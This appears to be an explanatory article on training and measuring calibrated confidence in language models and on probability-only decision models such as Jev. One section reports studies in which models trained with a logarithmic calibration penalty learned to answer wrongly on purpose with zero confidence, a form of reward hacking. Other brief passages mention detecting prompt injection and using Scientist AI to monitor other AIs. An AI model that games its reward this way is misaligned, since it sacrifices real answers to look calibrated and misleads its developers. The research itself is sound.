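Developers can use labelled examples to train a model to give better probabilities, as well as to correct its probabilities afterwards. What the model learns depends on how they score its answers.

### Why a reward for right answers encourages guessing

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. The model writes several answers to each question, a program grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

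Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If its best guess is right with probability p, guessing gives an average reward of p, which is higher than the reward for "I don't know" even when p is 1/365. If the model also states a confidence q, its average reward doesn't depend on q, so a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence receives the same reward as one stated with 5%.

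*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used this reward to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.37. A model with this accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would get the same figures, because it would be wrong 37% of the time.

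### Penalising the squared error

The alternative is to score the probability itself. If a statement is true with probability p and the model reports q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives q² − 2pq + p, which we can rewrite as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the reported probability q, and it is zero when q = p. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7 for a statement with a 70% chance of being true therefore raises the expected loss by 0.2² = 0.04.

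The training program uses only whether each statement was true, not p. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to a large group of statements that it can't tell apart, and 70% of them are true. The slope of the squared error determines how strongly each example moves the reported probability. A true statement moves it up in proportion to 2(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and a false one moves it down in proportion to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The average is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1.8 = −0.4, so the reported probability falls. The average is zero when the reported probability is 0.7.

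When a model returns its probabilities for "True" and "False" directly, developers can minimise this error by ordinary training. They can also use reinforcement learning, as *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) explains. The model picks "True" or "False" at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave to the verdict it picked. If the model gives "True" probability q and the actual probability is p, "True" earns p − q on average and "False" earns q − p. Both earn zero when q = p, so training favours neither. Without the subtraction, the reward has no such balance point, so training pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

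On average, this method changes the model in the same direction as minimising the Brier score, but with extra noise from the random picks. Antunes and colleagues therefore use the direct method when they know the labels. (TypeSafe AI calls its own method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published it.)

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, the proper scoring rule used in pretraining, charges −ln q for a true statement and −ln(1 − q) for a false one. It treats confident mistakes very differently from the squared error:

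| Probability given to a false statement | Squared error | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | 9.21 |

The squared error never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. An unlimited penalty helps discourage false certainty, but it also means a few wrongly labeled examples can dominate the training. Antunes and colleagues therefore add the two scores together.

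The missing limit causes more trouble when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Developers want answers that are both right and honestly rated, so they might give 1 for a right answer and subtract a penalty for miscalibration. But a model can then answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence. Its confidence is perfectly accurate, so it pays no penalty and ends with a reward of 0. An honest attempt has to earn more than that. If the best answer is right with probability p and the model reports q = p, the expected rewards are

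squared error: p − p(1 − p) = p²
logarithmic: p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

| Chance that the best answer is right | Reward with squared error | Reward with logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering incorrectly whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for right answers lowers this threshold, but Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus removes this incentive.

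They also produced the failure in a simple guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was perfect. With the squared error, accuracy was 34.4% and the ECE was 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not fail this way and reached 59.5% accuracy, slightly below the other methods.

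In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same failure on ordinary questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the logarithmic penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The squared error can cause this too if its weight is too high. Doubling the weight changes the reward for an honest attempt to 2p² − p, which is negative for p below 0.5, and accuracy on the hard questions fell to 10%. A logarithmic penalty with about a fifth of the weight did not visibly reduce accuracy.

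A model that only judges supplied statements can't cheat this way, because it can't influence whether a statement is true. Either score is safe for training such a model, even without a bonus for right answers.

### Training on the model's own graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to predict whether their own answers were right. They used the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. Each model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets, and the researchers labelled the answers as right or wrong. They tested the models on MMLU, both with multiple-choice options and without them. A stronger language model graded the free-form answers.

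The researchers compared three designs. The first was a small network that reads the model's last layer, much like SAPLMA, and leaves the language model unchanged. The second kept this network and also used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the language model. The third used LoRA too, but the researchers asked the model in words whether the answer was correct and read the probabilities of the two possible replies, as in P(True). This third design worked best on free-form answers, where even the weakest fine-tuned model had a much higher AUROC than any model the researchers had only prompted.

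Training on about 1,000 graded answers beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000, with only small gains after about 5,000. The training also needed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. Adding the penalty lowered the average ECE over the six models from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%, so it mainly corrected probabilities that were too high or too low and did little to help separate right answers from wrong ones.

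The trained probabilities carried over well to new subjects. The training data contained almost no social science, yet results there were similar to those in other fields. The probabilities also carried over between question formats, though moving from multiple-choice to free-form answers was harder than the reverse. The trained models also gave lower probabilities to answers to unanswerable questions.

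To find out what the models had learned, the researchers kept the right/wrong labels but replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect option, so a model could learn only which questions tend to be answered wrongly. This model did about as well as the small network on the last layer, but clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. The skill therefore involves both recognising difficult topics and checking the answer against the question. Little of it seems to be self-knowledge, because Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did.

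These models are from 2023, and the method may help newer ones less. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes a similar experiment with phi4 and about 20,000 examples. The preliminary results were not substantially better than those of simpler methods.

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer and another to judge the answer. Damani and colleagues wanted a single model to do both. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

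c − (q − c)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², as in the table above, so it gains both from finding better answers and from stating the right confidence. The researchers call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or **RLCR**.

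They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither, so low confidence was often justified. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows results on HotpotQA with all the needed paragraphs present, and averages over six datasets not used in training. "Separate classifier" means that a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained on graded answers, supplied the confidence.

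| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE | Other datasets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

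The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by at most about one point, which is within the margin of error. The AUROC also rose, which would not have happened if the model had only lowered all its probabilities by the same amount.

In a separate experiment on 15,000 math problems, RLCR cut the ECE on math from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after training for correctness only.

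Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Newer methods

Several groups have since tried to improve on RLCR. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull the model's weights in conflicting directions. Their method, DCPO, separates the two objectives. They report that on math and programming tasks, DCPO is about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning and better calibrated than the methods they compared it with.

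According to Tan and colleagues, DCPO penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, which isn't a proper scoring rule. That objection is weaker here than it would be if the target were always 0 or 1, because when the smoothed accuracy is 0.7, the penalty is lowest at a stated confidence of 0.7. Calibration then depends on how closely the smoothed accuracy matches the real chance of success.

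*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model on math problems to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. With models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, it had a lower ECE than the best method that states confidence only once, on both TriviaQA and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports better calibration than RLCR on two collections of exam questions. The three papers use different tests, so we can't tell from their results which method is best.

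Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Across most of their models and datasets, the models' errors shifted in the expected direction. A developer could use such rewards when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

RLCR does not always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train Qwen3-14B with a similar reward on trivia questions. In the longest run, the average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 for 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81 for most of the run. Supervised training from the same starting point reduced the ECE to 0.031. The researchers did little tuning of the reinforcement learning, so this is weak evidence against the method. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses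 the model already produces occasionally, so the reward has little effect if the model hardly ever writes "60%".

### What calibration training cannot add

Training can remove the first term in the formula (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second depends on how well the model can tell statements apart. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common kinds of statement, one true 90% of the time and the other 50%. Its best report is 0.7 for all of them, with a Brier score of 0.21. A model that could tell them apart would report 0.9 and 0.5 and score 0.17. Training can close part of this gap if the model has relevant information it has not been using, which may be why RLCR raised the AUROC, but a penalty on the stated confidence doesn't supply information the model lacks.

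On SimpleQA, a collection of questions about obscure facts, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.5% of the questions correctly before any training and 12.1% after RLCR on HotpotQA. One question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The model trained only for correctness named Laurence C. Smith, with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, "Dr. David W. Schiedek", but with 25% confidence, and wrote in its analysis that he was not a well-known figure in the field.

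Models also learn the mistakes of whoever grades the training answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on some type of question, but the grader rejects 10% of its right answers and accepts 5% of its wrong ones. The share marked as right is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815

and the model learns to state about 81%. If the developers test it with the same grader, it will look perfectly calibrated.

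Such errors are common with free-form answers. In HotpotQA, the official answer for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas is "Lithuanian-born French". Damani and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so "French" counts as wrong. For their math training, they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. Statements with a clear true-or-false label don't require matching different wordings, though the labels can still be wrong.

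### New kinds of question

RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the other datasets. This average includes errors in both directions:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, RLCR | ECE, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The accuracy figures are for RLCR. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the RLCR model must have been mainly underconfident, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't overstate its accuracy by more than 9 points on average. By the same reasoning, it must have been mainly overconfident on SimpleQA. Its confidence seems to partly reflect its success rate on the training questions, where it was right a little under half the time. The model trained for correctness has a better ECE on CommonsenseQA only because it states high confidence everywhere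 and these questions are easy. Its AUROC there was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR.

Other studies also find that discrimination and calibration carry over imperfectly to new tasks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained confidence estimates on one type of task, such as factual recall, logic or math, and found inconsistent improvements on another. *CALIBER* reports that calibration outside the training tasks remains difficult, despite its gains.

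More varied training data may help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate program on seven datasets together to estimate confidence, then applied it to GAIA, a test for AI agents that was not in its training data. The ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the better of two versions trained directly on GAIA. However, what the program learned from one task transferred best to similar tasks.

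Later training can also undo the calibration. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), a model trained first on using software tools and then on chemistry recovered its accuracy on chemistry questions but not its calibration. Checking only accuracy would have missed this, so developers need to measure calibration again after each round of training.

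## Models that return only probabilities

A decision model receives a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no text, unlike the models used in most of the methods described so far. TypeSafe AI opened early access to its decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. The company calls it a System One model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

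### One request, from text to code

A request to Jev contains a **state**, which is the material to judge, and one or more questions about it. The state can be plain text or a structured record, such as a customer's account details. There are three types of question, with limits that Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) list in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*:

| Type | The user supplies | Jev returns |
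|---|---|---|
| Noul | A statement or yes/no question | The probability of "yes" |
| Choice | Up to 255 options | A probability for each option |
| Score | A scale of 2 to 10 described levels | A probability for each level, and the average level |

"Noul" is short for Bernoulli, the distribution for events with two outcomes, as Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*.

Choice also returns a "confidence", which is not the probability that the answer is right. With K options and a highest probability of p, it is

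confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

The confidence is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when Jev gives one option a probability of 1. With two options at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the confidence is 0.5.

A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI uses Jev to find spam among the comments on a personal blog. Suppose someone posts the comment "tabsfsclkj". In the format that Hume (2026) shows in *Jev’s Architecture Unmasked*, the blog's software could send this request:

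```
{
  "state": "tabsfsclkj",
  "questions": {
    "spam": {
      "type": "noul",
      "instructions": "Is this a spam comment?"
    }
  }
}
```

Jev might return 0.98. The software stores the number as `spam_probability` and acts on it:

```
if spam_probability > 0.8:
    hide_comment()
```

The developer chooses the 0.8 threshold. If hiding a genuine comment is four times as bad as leaving spam up, and the probability of spam is p, then hiding the comment has an expected harm of 4(1 − p) and leaving it up has an expected harm of p. Hiding is therefore better when p is above 0.8. This works only if about 80% of the comments that Jev scores at 0.8 are spam.

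Deußer and colleagues sent 346,009 requests for $9.15, or about 38,000 per dollar, and each took 0.36 seconds on average. Extra questions about the same state add little time because Jev processes them in parallel. It answers each one without using its answers to the others, so the answers need not be consistent. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on Jev and similar models, describes an experiment with questions about a series of numerical thresholds. The rules of probability require the answers to move in only one direction as the threshold rises, but Jev's did not in 25 of 48 groups of questions.

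### What TypeSafe documents, and what outsiders infer

TypeSafe AI recommends asking questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and splitting anything harder into separate questions whose answers developers combine in their own code. The company also publishes a list of weaknesses. According to Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, Jev 1.13 does not count reliably, loses accuracy on questions that need several linked facts, and gets worse as the state fills with irrelevant material. Deußer and colleagues add that TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and English as Jev's primary language. On a reading test in 122 language varieties, they measured 97.2% accuracy in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

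TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, training data or reward. Almeida calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions and says it optimises for honest probabilities. This suggests a proper scoring rule like those in the previous section, but we can't tell from this which rule it is or where the labels come from. The source of the labels matters because a model also learns their mistakes. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe's published evaluations compare Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. If Jev makes the same mistake as both of them, its answer is scored as correct.

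Hume tried to work out Jev's design by sending it about 10,000 requests and measuring, for example, how response time changes with input length. He infers that Jev is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In his account, it reads the state once, processes each question in a separate branch, and converts the result directly into probabilities. He considers the shared reading and the direct output well supported. His least certain guess is that only part of the network is active for any given input. These findings concern speed and structure, so they don't show whether the probabilities are accurate.

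Repeating an identical request can occasionally change the answer. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 labels changed. In another, all 2.4 million answers were two-decimal numbers between 0.01 and 1.00. If Noul always rounds this way, the lowest probability it can give to "Adam Kalai's birthday is 15 June" is 0.01, more than three times the correct 0.003 for a model that knows nothing about him.

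Jev also gives no reasons for its numbers. Willison asked it "Good city?" about each city in the San Francisco Bay Area, and it gave Cupertino the highest number and East Palo Alto the lowest. He worries that bias could go unnoticed in such numbers, for example if an employer used Jev to rank job applicants.

### Problems with a known probability

*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) uses problems for which the correct probability is known, whereas ordinary tests can only compare a probability with what turned out to be true. In one problem, a collection contains 800 objects called "zor" and 200 called "nif", so the correct probability for "The sampled object is a zor" is 0.8. Other problems involve conditional probabilities or Bayes' rule. The dataset, Sys1Cal-v1, presents 92 problems in several forms, such as a table, a ratio or a sentence, for a total of 365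 items.

Porcedda sent each item to Jev ten times and averaged the answers. He used all three question types. For Score questions, he converted the levels, which ran from "Completely false" to "Completely true", into a number between 0 and 1. He also tested SemIf, an open model that answers Choice questions.

| Model and question type | Mean absolute error | Average difference between forms of the same problem |
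|---|---|---|
| Jev, Noul | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, Score | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, Choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, Choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

An error of 0.236 is large, because always answering 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25 if the correct probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Choice tended to give "True" a very high probability when the correct probability was at least 0.5. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports a similar result from a test with a fair die. Choice picked the face 1 in all 400 trials, with an average probability of 82.9%, when the correct probability was 16.7%.

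Porcedda suggests that Jev internally assigns some probability to a third answer, "uncertain", which Choice discards before rescaling the rest. For example, if Jev's probabilities are 0.40 for "True", 0.23 for "False" and 0.37 for "uncertain", Choice returns 0.40 / 0.63 = 0.63 for "True". A correction based on this idea reduced the average error from 0.236 to 0.120. But Porcedda fitted the correction to Sys1Cal-v1 itself, so it may help less on new problems. A lean towards "True" combined with ordinary overconfidence would produce a similar pattern, and he acknowledges that his results don't prove the third answer exists.

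For a yes/no question, then, Noul looks better than a Choice between "True" and "False". Another weakness of Choice is that it relies heavily on the names of the options. Sun and colleagues, cited by Tang and Zheng, swapped the names "yes" and "no" but left their definitions in place. The AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, although every answer was still one of the permitted options.

Each item in Sys1Cal-v1 supplies the numbers that determine the answer, so Jev only has to read them and do the calculation. Sys1Cal-v1 therefore doesn't test factual knowledge, such as people's birthdays.

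### Tests on labelled data

Deußer and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of Jev, on 37 public datasets. They compared it with two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. For the open models, they took the probabilities of the tokens for the permitted answer codes and rescaled them to sum to 1. The prompt told the models to reply with only an answer code, and for 99% of the questions, at least 93% of the probability was on permitted codes, so rescaling discarded very little.

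| Type of question | Average probability of "yes", Jev | Share that were "yes" | ECE, Jev | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | – | – | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| Noul, one label per text | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Noul, many labels per text | 0.209 | 0.041 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

Choice did worst on Sys1Cal-v1 but best here, probably because most questions in these datasets have a clear answer that Jev usually gets right, so a probability close to 1 is appropriate. On science exam questions, its accuracy was 98.8% and its ECE 0.005. On a dataset of emotions in short texts, where the labels are unreliable, its accuracy was 58.5% and its ECE 0.279. Choice was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets where it was used.

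Islam, who works for the consultancy Verne, found this overconfidence within one task. She had Jev sort 1,232 messages to a bank from the public Banking77 dataset into 77 categories. Jev's average confidence was 88.1%, but only 79.5% of its answers were right. It gave 41% of its answers a confidence of 1.0, and 97.5% of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44% were right. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly 0, so lowering the threshold or taking its second choice would not recover it.

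This is one small test by a company with services to sell, but Deußer and colleagues found almost the same accuracy (79.7%) and ECE (0.087, compared with 0.086) on 3,076 messages from the same dataset. Both tests used Choice, so neither result is evidence about Noul.

Noul was slightly underconfident when there was one label per text. Underconfidence can matter even when discrimination is excellent. On 116 prompts, some of which were written to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, Jev had an AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but missed half of the attacks.

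Jev's probabilities were too high when the questions covered many labels for the same text, such as 28 different emotions. At the averages in the table, its answers to 28 questions would imply about six matching emotions when only about one applies. Deußer and colleagues attribute this to asking each question separately, since one question gives no indication that few of the other labels can be true. Choosing a threshold for each label from training data raised the F₁ score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.50 to 0.75 on a dataset of unfair contract terms.

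Whether Jev is better calibrated than an ordinary language model depends on the model. Averaged over 33 datasets, Jev's ECE was 0.074, Qwen's was 0.075 and Gemma's was 0.184. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats seven political science studies, found that Jev had lower calibration error than GPT-6 Luna on all eight text-labelling tasks. It found no consistent difference between Jev and Qwen3.8-27B.

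*Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García, 2026) found that Jev's probabilities were the best calibrated on 1,373 medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with 0.146. Jev gave about half of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93.4% of those were correct. But GPT-6 Sol was just as accurate when it answered a similar share of the questions. The correct option for 162 questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", which Jev chose only 10.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 8.6%.

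There is much less evidence on how well Jev can tell whether a factual statement is true when the request includes no other text. In all the yes/no datasets of Deußer and colleagues, the question is about a text in the request, such as whether a passage supports a claim. The dataset that most clearly requires outside knowledge is about whether a contract clause is void under German law. Jev had an AUROC of 0.784 there, and changing the threshold did not help.

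On MMLU, which tests knowledge with exam questions, Jev had 91.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.025. It was more accurate on subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), even though TypeSafe warns about arithmetic. Both open models were less accurate on the calculation subjects. Moving the answers to different letters did not lower Jev's accuracy, and removing the question lowered it to 31.5%, so Jev had not just memorised letters or sets of options. The researchers consider it most plausible that Jev saw MMLU questions in training. If so, its calibration on MMLU is weak evidence of its calibration on facts it has not seen.

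### When the base rate changes

In *Jev can't be calibrated*, Molas (2026) objects that no company can promise calibrated probabilities for data it has never seen. Two blogs might define spam in the same way but receive very different amounts of it. If they send Jev the same comment and question, they get the same probability, which can't match the frequencies on both blogs.

Suppose half the comments on a blog are spam. Jev gives 100 of the comments a 0.8 probability of being spam, and 80 of them are. On another blog, only 10% of comments are spam. If nothing else differs, spam is a fifth as common there and genuine comments are 1.8 times as common, so we would expect Jev to give 0.8 to 16 spam comments and 36 genuine ones, instead of 80 and 20. The share of spam among the comments given 0.8 would then be 16 / 52 = 0.31.

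In general, if the base rate changes from π to π′,

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

For the second blog, this gives odds of 4 × (1/9) = 0.44, which again corresponds to a probability of 0.31. To hide only comments that are at least 80% likely to be spam, the blog's software would need a threshold of about 0.97 instead of 0.8. The formula assumes that spam looks the same on both blogs and that genuine comments do too. If the second blog gets better-written spam, the error could be larger.

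The same problem occurs in real tests. Tang and Zheng describe a study in which Jev looked for misbehaviour by AI systems. Its ECE was 0.047 on the pooled data, but the median for individual benchmarks was 0.168, because Jev's average probability differed from each benchmark's base rate. In the pooled data, overestimates on some benchmarks offset underestimates on others. The problem also occurred with the rare labels in the test by Deußer and colleagues.

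Users can correct this with their own labelled cases, as Molas himself recommends. He suggests Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and c:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + c

The number c moves all the probabilities up or down, so it can correct for a new base rate. For the second blog, a is 1 and c is log(1/9), or about −2.2. Temperature scaling has no c, so it can't correct for a base rate, though it can reduce overconfidence. On Islam's banking messages, a temperature fitted on 50 labelled cases cut the median ECE on other messages from 0.092 to 0.059. Fitting it on 400 cases lowered the median only to 0.058.

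Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, tested recalibration on police reports of traffic accidents in Texas. Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the statements it judged were true, while people found that 2.7% were. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the reports, lowered the calibration error on the other half from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Rafe and Das estimate that a few thousand human judgements, or about 3.4 hours of work per person, are enough to prepare Jev for five million reports. Recalibration is harder for rare events because, at a base rate of 2.7%, 100 labelled cases contain only about three true ones, too few for a reliable fit.

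Another answer to Molas is that the two blogs can send different inputs. One of them could add "About 10% of comments on this blog are spam" to the state, and a good model would then return a lower probability. Whether Jev adjusts by the right amount needs testing. Its low error with Noul on Sys1Cal-v1 is encouraging, since some of those problems require this kind of update. But Molas cites a case in which Jev gave a fair coin a 0.92 probability of heads. The blog's owner also has to know the base rate, and finding it usually means labelling a sample of comments anyway.

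### Rival decision models

Several companies released similar models within weeks. Microsoft's is Microsoft-Decision-1 (Smith, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, 13 October 2026), which is available through Microsoft Foundry and OpenRouter. Cloudflare's model, Clef, appears in the references of *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026), a paper on testing decision models for demographic bias. Understanding AI also lists Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that have built such models, but does not name the models.

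Independent developers and researchers have built open versions, so outsiders can see how these produce their probabilities. Tang and Zheng describe the designs of several:

| Model | Released by | Built on | Source of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemIf | GitHub user TheoLeeCJ | Qwen3.5-4B, with no further training | Token probabilities of the option letters |
| JevLite | Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, with further training | Token probabilities of the options |
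| this-that-model-1.0 | Cheng, Dai and Sun | A text model with 1.88 billion parameters | The model's internal state, compared with each option's label |
| Laya | Developer NandhaKishorM | ModernBERT-large, a model for analysing text | A score for a marker placed at each option |

The first two read token probabilities, as Kadavath and colleagues did in 2022. *SO-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, counts this as one way to build them. By that definition, any language model becomes a decision model if the software around it reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and never generates text from it.

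It's unclear how much a model gains from being designed to return only probabilities. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluate such a model, 21 don't compare it with the token probabilities of an ordinary language model. Ren and colleagues made this comparison by training one version of a Qwen model to write its answer and another version of the same model to return probabilities. The AUROC was 0.950 for the first and 0.972 for the second, and both had an ECE of 0.050 after temperature scaling. In another study, a special output layer and ordinary token probabilities gave the same accuracy. Tang and Zheng conclude that the underlying model and its training matter more than how the model outputs probabilities.

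Jev's clearest advantage is speed. It also cost far less than the best models in most of the studies reviewed in *JEV versus LLMs*, but the paper found little advantage over the cheaper models available in autumn 2026. Jev can also be less accurate. On 14 of 15 social-science text-labelling tasks, it did worse than the best language model for the task.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes **Scientist AI**, a more ambitious system that would also answer questions with probabilities. It is a research proposal, whereas Jev is a product, and it differs from Jev mainly in where the probabilities would come from.

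The system would have two parts. A world model proposes hypotheses that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Each hypothesis h gets a weight, P(h | data), which is higher if it was plausible to begin with and explains the data well. The probability of a statement is the weighted average over all the hypotheses:

P(statement | data) = Σₕ P(h | data) × P(statement | h)

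Suppose a town's archive says that a bridge opened in 1932. One hypothesis is that the archive is reliable. It has a weight of 0.7 and gives the statement a probability of 0.95. The other is that the archive copied the date from an unreliable newspaper. It has a weight of 0.3 and gives the statement 0.20. The answer is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.725

A system that picked only the better hypothesis would answer 0.95. Scientist AI keeps both, which is meant to stop it from being very confident when the data also fit another explanation.

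Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to explain the world without having goals of its own or trying to please people. One proposed use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes serious harm, and separate software would block the action if that probability was above a set limit. The spam example divides the work in the same way, but a wrong estimate here could do much more harm.

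The main difficulty is that there are far too many possible hypotheses to list, so a neural network would have to approximate their weights, and that approximation can be overconfident too. The average also leaves out any explanation that the world model doesn't generate. If the hypotheses don't include the archive having copied an error, the answer for the bridge becomes 0.95, even if the bridge opened in 1931.

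## What "cannot hallucinate" covers and what it does not

In his announcement, Almeida writes that Jev is "optimized for structured outputs and *can't* hallucinate". He gives his reasons in a table that compares Jev with language models. It lists hallucinations among the things that generated text can turn out to be, along with chat responses, code and refusals. Jev's outputs, in contrast, are "defined in advance". The Indian Express gives the same reason and adds that users supply the context. The argument seems to be this:

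1. A hallucination is text that a model makes up.
2. Jev writes no text. It returns numbers, or options from a list that the user wrote beforehand.
3. So Jev can't hallucinate.

If that is what hallucination means, the conclusion follows, and it is useful. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research with invented court cases. A decision model choosing from a list of real cases could have picked an irrelevant case, but not an invented one. It also cannot return a word where the software expects a number.

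This guarantee comes from the output format, so it holds no matter how little the model knows. A program that returned random numbers between 0 and 1 would have it too. The guarantee also depends on who writes the options. If a chatbot writes the list of court cases, the decision model may well choose an invented one.

An answer can fit a fixed format and still be false. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday were all real dates in the requested format. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 said 2 or 3 in ten attempts, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues count these answers as hallucinations too. A list of permitted answers from 0 to 8 would have allowed all of them.

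### Four errors that a fixed format allows

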